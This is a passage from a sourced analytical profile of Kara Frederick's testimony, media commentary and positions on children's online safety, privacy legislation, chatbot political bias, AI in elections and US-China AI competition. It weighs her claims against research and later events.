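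Gus Bilirakis of Florida, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, asked how the two bills would curb the companies' power. Frederick said they would bring transparency, and that a private right of action, which lets individuals as well as the government sue, was critical to enforcing them. This position was unusual for a conservative witness, because many Republicans and business groups had long opposed private lawsuits in privacy bills. APRA contained such a right, but KOSA left enforcement to government officials.

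Even APRA's right to sue was narrower than Frederick's argument required. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law testified that a 2022 bill would have let people sue over the collection of their sensitive data, while APRA let them sue only over its transfer. That is a serious omission if collection is the root of the problem.

Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, asked about companies' pursuit of ever younger users. Frederick replied that the companies were pursuing children whose consciences were "not properly formed," according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. She agreed that the law should give young users specific protections.

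Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, asked whether algorithms could target advertisements without misusing data. Frederick did not really answer him, and instead talked about the potential for corruption and about China's ruling party, which she said makes extensive use of dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military applications). According to Tiber Creek Group's summary of the hearing (2024), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital civil-liberties group, was more helpful, saying that advertisers could match ads to the page a person is reading or use data a company has gathered from its own customers.

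Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, suggested that companies should have to get people's consent before collecting their data (an opt-in), rather than leaving them to opt out. In SIFMA's account, Frederick called this an interesting idea. In Tiber Creek's, she agreed that default settings should be the most stringent. That is a firmer commitment and fits her argument better, since few people change their defaults.

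AI came up when Jeff Duncan, a South Carolina Republican, asked who posed the greatest threat to Americans' data. Frederick named the Chinese Communist Party, citing China's intelligence laws and its growing AI capabilities.

Frederick agreed with Democrats on a good deal. She told Debbie Dingell of Michigan that requiring companies to build in privacy from the start would help regulation keep pace with technology, and like Jain and Brody, she supported private lawsuits. All six witnesses considered APRA the best chance of passing a general privacy law, according to R Street's *Strong Bipartisan Commitment to Pass Comprehensive Federal Privacy and Security Legislation Continues* (2024).

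### The evidence on children

Frederick testified that research was "finally beginning to reify a causal link" between social media and harm to children. Her example was a University of North Carolina study that Maria Maza and colleagues published in JAMA Pediatrics in January 2023. They asked 169 sixth- and seventh-graders how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. About once a year for three years, they scanned the students' brains while the students waited for signs of social approval or disapproval. Brain regions involved in reward and attention grew more sensitive to the expected feedback in the students who checked most often, and less sensitive in the others.

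Frederick first described this accurately, saying that frequent checking "could be associated with" such changes. She then restated it as "habitual social media use is rewiring the brains of kids," which the study does not show. The researchers did not assign anyone to check more or less often, so children who were already becoming more sensitive to approval may have checked more often because of it. The researchers also did not establish that the change was harmful.

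She had made a similar leap in January 2024, when five chief executives appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Expert Responds to Big Tech CEOs Failure to Protect Kids Online* (2024), she cited the same study, and one from Cambridge, as evidence of a "direct link." The Cambridge study, by Amy Orben and colleagues, found that heavier social media use at certain ages, such as 11 to 13 for girls, predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later, but also that lower life satisfaction predicted heavier use. Zuckerberg told the senators that existing research "has not shown a causal link," according to Techno Sapiens' *Debates about social media and kids' mental health are getting us nowhere*. That fairly described most of the research, though it does not mean that social media is harmless.

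In 2021 Frederick had cited Facebook's own research, in which 32 percent of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. The figure is often misread as a share of all girls. It also relies on the girls' own judgment of what caused their feelings, which no survey can check without a comparison group. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, all except body image, girls who struggled were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. The survey is better evidence of what Facebook knew than of how much harm Instagram did. Surveys of parents have the same weakness, because parents can't observe how their children would have fared without social media. *The Case Against Social Media*, published by After Babel, cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 44 percent of parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health.

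Studies that follow children over time disagree. In a 2024 review reproduced in a court filing, *Declaration of Adam Sieff* (2024), the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that hundreds of researchers had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations." Where a link did appear over time, she wrote, it suggested that troubled young people use social media more. But in a 2025 study of nearly 12,000 American children, Jason Nagata and colleagues found that increases in use came before increases in depressive symptoms, not the other way round. A University of Manchester study of about 25,000 pupils then found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

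Experiments are better at showing causes because they randomly assign who stops using a platform. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid thousands of American adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, the participants most similar to the girls in Facebook's survey. The experiment included no children and did not test what happens when a whole school gives up an app at once. Frederick's claim of a causal link is therefore easier to defend now than in 2024, but only as a small average effect that may be larger for young women. This research does not support her language about rewiring.

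### The objections

In *Testimony of Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2024) objected to the private lawsuits that Frederick wanted. She was a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission and spoke for a coalition that included AT&T, Comcast and T-Mobile. Companies often require customers to take disputes to private arbitration, and the draft would cancel that requirement whenever someone alleged a "substantial privacy harm." Ohlhausen considered that term far too broad. She warned that lawyers would file frivolous class actions, and that companies would have only six months to comply before the suits could begin.

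Jain replied to such objections in *Testimony of Samir C. Jain* (2024), arguing that the commission could not police every company, so people needed a way to act when officials lacked the resources or the desire. The draft also reduced the risk of class actions over trivial violations by generally limiting plaintiffs to their actual losses plus legal costs. Such suits pay best when a law sets a fixed sum for each violation, and APRA kept fixed sums only in certain cases under Illinois and California law. Ohlhausen's complaint about the six-month deadline is harder to answer.

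Other business groups and free-market conservatives were wary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the draft "deeply flawed and unworkable," partly because it relied on the "private trial bar" for enforcement. The National Taxpayers Union, which favors low taxes and limited government, urged caution. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, firmly opposed many of its main provisions, as Duball reported in *US House subcommittee kicks off draft American Privacy Rights Act consideration*.

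Jain disagreed with Frederick about age verification for children. She had recommended Florida's new social media law as a model. Jain noted that a platform can sometimes tell from a user's activity that the user is a child. He warned that checking everyone's age may require a platform to collect driver's licenses or similar documents it would otherwise not need, from adults as well as children. That conflicts with data minimization. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed a breach that may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had held to settle disputes about age.

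Jain also feared that KOSA would let officials sue platforms over lawful material the officials considered harmful, when researchers do not agree on what is harmful. Teenagers with abusive parents might lose information they need. The industry group NetChoice likewise called KOSA censorship in *Protecting Privacy & Child Safety* (2024). Supporters answered that the bill regulated design and not content, but the two are hard to separate when the feature is an algorithm that chooses content. Frederick told Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, that KOSA struck the right balance. In 2021 she had warned against "weaponizing federal government power" over speech, and KOSA carried some of that risk.

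### What became of the bills

APRA failed within months. In June 2024, Rodgers removed its civil rights protections and algorithm assessments to try to win over Republicans. Heritage praised the bill the next day, although it no longer contained the assessments Frederick had defended in April. House Republican leaders still objected, and Rodgers canceled the committee's June 27 vote shortly before it was due to start. She retired at the end of that Congress.

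KOSA got further, passing the Senate in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, together with an update to the children's privacy law. The House committee then approved a version that dropped the duty to protect minors' mental health, according to Tech Policy Press' *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance*, but the full House never voted on it.

Thayer (2025), president of the Digital Progress Institute and a supporter of KOSA, told senators the following year that privacy bills had failed because they "attempt to do too much all at once." House Republicans took a similar approach that December, considering 19 separate child-safety bills (The Washington Times, 2025). The subcommittee advanced 18 of them, including a new version of KOSA without a duty of care, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*. General privacy legislation returned separately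 in 2026 as the SECURE Data Act (Fitzgerald, *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*).

Juries acted before Congress did. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and imposed $375 million in penalties. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. In a case like hers, a jury decides whether a product probably harmed one person, so the verdict is weak evidence of how the apps affect the average teenager. Even if the average effect is small, a few teenagers could be severely harmed.

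The Los Angeles case supports Frederick's belief in private lawsuits, though the plaintiff sued under ordinary negligence law and needed neither bill. Her case was about the apps' design, not data collection. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, KOSA's lead Republican sponsor in the Senate, also emphasized design at a hearing after the verdicts. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA* reports her saying that courts were starting to see children's safety online as "a platform design issue" rather than a question of content.

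## Television, op-eds and interviews on Big Tech and AI

Frederick spoke on television far more often than she testified, mostly to conservative audiences. She was already commenting on Fox News about the technology hearings of 2020. *Kara Frederick in the News*, a list kept by the National Security Institute at George Mason University, where she was a fellow, has 45 entries from April 2022 to September 2024, 25 of them from Fox News and Fox Business. The list is incomplete and mixes interviews with passing mentions, but it gives a fair idea of her subjects, which were TikTok, censorship, children's use of social media and, from 2023, AI.

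Politico published a five-question interview with Frederick on September 6, 2024, and her Heritage biography mentions appearances on CBS's *60 Minutes*, NPR and the BBC.

### Censorship and the Zuckerberg letter

Mark Zuckerberg's August 2024 letter to Jim Jordan covered both the Biden administration's pressure over COVID-19 and Facebook's handling of the New York Post's 2020 story about Hunter Biden's laptop. The FBI had warned the company about a possible Russian disinformation operation involving the Biden family. When the story appeared, Facebook sent it to fact-checkers and reduced its reach while waiting for their answer. In a passage quoted in Racket News' *Zuckerberg Defies the Borg*, Zuckerberg conceded that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. He said Facebook no longer demoted American posts while waiting for fact-checkers. Pringle's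 *Zuckerberg blasts Biden administration for pressuring Meta to censor COVID content* (2024) reported that he also vowed not to give in to government pressure over content from any future administration.

Two days after the letter, Frederick said on Fox Business that Big Tech censorship was "full steam ahead." The letter was poor evidence that censorship was continuing, since Zuckerberg was describing events of 2020 and 2021 and a policy he had since dropped. That October, Frederick and her Heritage colleague Daniel Cochrane wrote in an op-ed for The Daily Signal that the FBI had worked with Facebook and Twitter to suppress the laptop story, and that the same could happen again before the 2024 election.

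This goes further than the evidence. A warning about Russian operations is not a request to suppress a particular story, and the journalist Matt Taibbi, who reviewed Twitter's internal records, saw no sign of government involvement in its decision. But the suspicion is understandable, because the FBI had held the laptop since December 2019 and could have told the companies it was genuine.

Republicans in Congress read the letter much as Frederick did. Tom Emmer, the House majority whip, said it proved that the administration had pressured Facebook to censor Americans, according to The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter* (2024). The White House replied that companies should consider how their actions affect the public "while making independent choices," as quoted in DW's *Zuckerberg*. Armstrong (2024) called the complaints baseless in Media Matters' *Right-wing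 media revive false claims of censorship following Mark Zuckerberg’s letter*. That is too dismissive, since Zuckerberg described months of pressure and Google gave Jordan's committee a similar account in September 2025. Frederick's claim about the present held up less well, because within five months of the letter Meta had announced the end of its American fact-checking program.

She made an exception for Elon Musk's X, telling Fox Business in April 2024 that it was the last free speech platform "for everyone." Musk had loosened the platform's rules, but X had also restricted some accounts in Turkey at the government's demand just before the country's 2023 election.

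Frederick drew criticism from the libertarian Cato Institute as well as from the left. In a review of her Heritage paper *Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism*, Cato complained of "imprecision, factual errors, and vague political rhetoric." It regarded her main recommendations as a retreat from conservative principles about a free economy.

After Trump's election, Frederick predicted a crackdown on Big Tech in the Fox News interview *Kara Frederick tells Big Tech titans the ‘enforcers are coming to town’*. The administration continued the antitrust cases it inherited, with mixed results. A judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser in September 2025, and another ruled for Meta that November. The companies were doing rather well politically. UnHerd (2025) described technology executives lining up at the inauguration and placed the biggest companies "inside the GOP tent."

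### Political bias in chatbots

In February 2024, users found that Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, would draw Nazi soldiers, Vikings and America's founders as people of various races. It also refused to draw a white scientist but would draw black, Hispanic and Asian ones, according to NewsBusters' *Laura Ingraham Pans Google After Chatbot Failures Cost Google $90 Billion* (2024). Google apologized and suspended the feature.

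On February 26 Frederick told the Fox News host Laura Ingraham that Gemini's results were "not an accident." She cited old tweets about racism and white privilege by Jack Krawczyk, the Google director responsible for Gemini, and said the technology reflected the biases in those tweets. She also said that Google's "echo chamber" had seen nothing wrong with the results and that "this rot goes very, very deep."

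Google said instead that it had adjusted Gemini to show a wider range of people but had failed to exempt requests where a range made no sense. Image generators learn from existing pictures, so without such an adjustment, they will tend to draw doctors as white men if most pictures of doctors show white men. Fortune (2024) likewise called the episode an "ill-conceived attempt to overcome AI's inherent racial biases."

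Frederick was right that somebody at Google had decided to vary the people in the pictures. It is much less likely that anybody wanted images of black Nazis, which humiliated the company and helped push its shares down by more than 4 percent. Krawczyk's tweets are evidence of his politics, but weak evidence of how engineers tuned the model. Frederick has better support in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), where several former employees said the failure came from a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. They knew the company from the inside, but people who complain to the press may not be typical of its staff.

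Research on chatbots' written answers mostly supports her claim that they lean left. In a 2024 study, David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of the conversational models scored left of center. Models not yet trained for conversation scored near the middle, which suggests the lean comes from that training, but their answers were often incoherent. Questionnaires are also an artificial test, and Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models could give different answers when they wrote freely instead of picking an option.

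Sean Westwood and colleagues used a more realistic method in 2025, asking about 10,000 Americans to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a leftward slant in many of them. Google's models were among the least slanted, though the company had already had a year to change them. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the slant, so at least some of it is easy to correct.

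In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order cites the pictures of Vikings and founders as an example. Frederick was on the White House staff by then, but no source credits her with the order. In March 2026 the conservative author Wynton Hall alleged that Gemini had flagged Republican senators' rhetoric as hate speech and no Democrat's, according to Fox News' *Google admits role in Biden censorship push*. That comparison, like the 53-to-1 count Frederick cited in 2021, is hard to interpret without knowing what each side's senators had said.

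Frederick told Ingraham that "technology is not neutral," a phrase she had used three months earlier in a much calmer passage of a written statement to senators. There she contrasted American AI with China's, which must by law "uphold the core socialist values," and concluded that the United States should offer democratic alternatives. On Fox, she used the phrase to support an accusation against a named employee and his company, and she didn't propose anything in the remarks NewsBusters quoted.

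### AI and elections

Frederick wrote that statement for one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organized them because he thought ordinary hearings were insufficient for AI. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists her at the fifth forum, on democracy and elections, on November 8. She took part in a personal capacity.

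Frederick warned that almost anyone could now make a convincing fake recording of a politician. She also expected campaigns and hostile states to use AI to profile voters, predict their behavior and write propaganda for narrow groups, such as voters in a West Coast swing district on election night. In her most alarming scenario, hackers would take over a US government account just before a vote and post AI-generated pictures of a terrorist attack or martial law. In 2020, hackers had taken over a Kuwaiti state media account and falsely reported an American troop withdrawal.

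Frederick acknowledges in her footnotes that whole portions came from a report she co-wrote in 2018, well before ChatGPT. The general warning held up. In January 2024 an operative used a fake of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their primary, a case Frederick discussed on Fox News. But the 2024 elections went better than many people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that about half of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world were not deceptive, and that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. After the American vote, Frederick joined the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's panel *Elections in the Age of AI*.

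Later research also complicates her worry about tailored propaganda. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and published the results in Science in December 2025. Conversations with the models changed political opinions, but tailoring the arguments to each person added little. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, which tended to become less accurate as the models became more persuasive. A campaign might therefore gain more from a fluent but unreliable chatbot than from detailed voter profiles.

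Frederick's first remedy was to label and watermark AI material in campaigns. Other participants had doubts. Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League pointed out that Adobe had correctly labeled AI images of the Israel-Gaza war when it sold them, but the labels did nothing once people spread the images without them. Jennifer Huddleston of Cato worried that a broad rule might require a warning on a political video just because software had written its captions. A narrower rule could solve Huddleston's problem, but Eisenstat's is harder, and someone who wants to deceive voters will not volunteer a label.

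Frederick also proposed building AI tools that would "detect, analyze, and disrupt disinformation." This is hard to reconcile with her attacks on platforms for removing what they considered misinformation. She did not say who would decide what counted as disinformation, or how automated removal would avoid the mistakes she had criticized in 2021.

By late 2025 more than half the states had laws on political deepfakes, while Congress had passed no general rule for AI in campaign advertising. Courts have limited what states can do. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other because it violated the First Amendment.

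### Surveillance and competition with China

Frederick made her fullest argument about AI in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, an October 2023 Fox News op-ed written with Jake Denton, then a research associate at Heritage. Frederick and Denton (2023) objected to President Biden's promise to work with "our competitors" on AI. They argued that cooperation would let the Chinese Communist Party help write the rules for a technology it uses for repression, and might also strengthen its military.

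Much of their evidence concerned surveillance. In Xinjiang, the authorities use AI to flag whole categories of people for detention. The company iFlytek was helping develop software that could pick out individual voices in phone calls. China was also selling such systems abroad, with 296 surveillance relationships in 96 countries by their count. One was in Ecuador, where Huawei had helped build a network of more than 4,000 cameras for the police and intelligence services.

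These are good reasons not to help China build surveillance tools, but weaker reasons to refuse all cooperation, because governments can agree on limits without sharing technology, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. A month after the op-ed, China joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These agreements required little of China, but they did not give it the power Frederick feared.

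The dispute continues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a position close to Frederick's when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted two Chinese academics to discuss AI safety. According to Pekingnology, Bessent replied that the real threat was letting any other nation "set the global standard."

Frederick and Denton wanted American companies to release parts of their AI openly, so that outsiders could find possible abuses and American designs would spread before Chinese ones. Their example was OpenAI's 2019 release of a smaller version of GPT-2. It is an odd choice, because OpenAI at first held back the full version for fear that people would misuse it. Releasing models openly also helps rivals. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's openly released model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since taken the lead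 in open models, so what Frederick wanted to prevent has largely happened.

In 2024 Frederick put more emphasis on values. She said on a Blaze Media podcast that products designed with American values and better privacy would give the country a "strategic advantage" (summarized in Blaze Media, *Can we win the tech cold war with China?*). That July she told the National Conservatism Conference that such products would be a "bulwark" against Chinese language models (Pero, 2024, *Some ‘Affirmative’ Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers*).

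Some evidence supports her concern. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. But it is hard to decide what American values require. Frederick saw bias in Google's decision to make Gemini's pictures more diverse, though Google presumably thought it was expressing an American value.

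### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Frederick wanted rules for AI, but fewer than Democrats did. Her conference talk included a "digital bill of rights" protecting the ability of families and individuals "to process and compute as they see fit." Montana enacted a similar protection in April 2025. Its Right to Compute Act lets the state restrict private computing only when the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. This could protect people from meddling regulators, but also make it harder to regulate a dangerous system before it causes harm.

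Her clearest remarks came on December 9, 2024, at *International AI Policy* (2024), a conference held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to MeriTalk, she described a conservative vision of ambitious technology with "less regulatory constraints," but also said that "guardrails matter" and that a Wild West approach had not worked elsewhere in technology. She added that the term "AI safety" had become "radioactive in some very conservative circles." Brandon Pugh of R Street, on the same panel, said regulation was "not the answer to our problems" and preferred standards and best practices.

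Pugh's approach is more flexible, but companies can abandon voluntary standards when they become expensive. Frederick's position avoids that problem only if her guardrails are binding, and in these remarks she did not say which ones should be. She was more specific in earlier writing with Denton, which called on Congress to promote explainable AI, meaning methods that show how a system reached its output, so that the people affected could audit it. The aim is sensible, but engineers can only partly achieve it with large language models. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke computer scientist who attended another of Schumer's forums, wanted a stricter rule that would forbid opaque models in high-stakes decisions wherever an understandable model would be equally accurate.

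In her forum statement, Frederick also called for privacy to be part of the design. She recommended federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices without collecting their data in one place, and differential privacy. She described differential privacy as withholding personal details while sharing less personal ones, but it usually works by adding random noise to results to hide whether a particular person's data was included.

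Frederick is not known to have said whether advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. She appeared on an episode of *The Buck Sexton Show* called "Will AI Destroy us All?", but the title does not reveal her answer. Her op-ed and forum statement address people misusing AI, not systems escaping human control. She did not participate in Schumer's separate forum on "doomsday scenarios."

### After January 2025

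Frederick has made no known public statement on technology policy since joining the White House. The Trump-Vance transition paid her $7,000, according to her disclosure on ProPublica, so she may have been working for it when she made her last comments on the incoming administration. The filing does not give the dates of that work.

The Trump administration has moved toward lighter regulation, as Frederick and her fellow panelists expected. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety," which Frederick had called radioactive. A policy framework released on March 20, 2026, proposed overriding state AI laws. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) criticized the proposal for removing some of the few protections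 against catastrophic risk. On June 2, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* called it "Mythos-inspired," after a powerful Anthropic model.

No source credits Frederick with any of these decisions, and it is unclear what she thinks of overriding the states. Her former employer has published an objection by another researcher. *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that overriding the states without federal standards would let AI companies escape accountability for the harm they cause.
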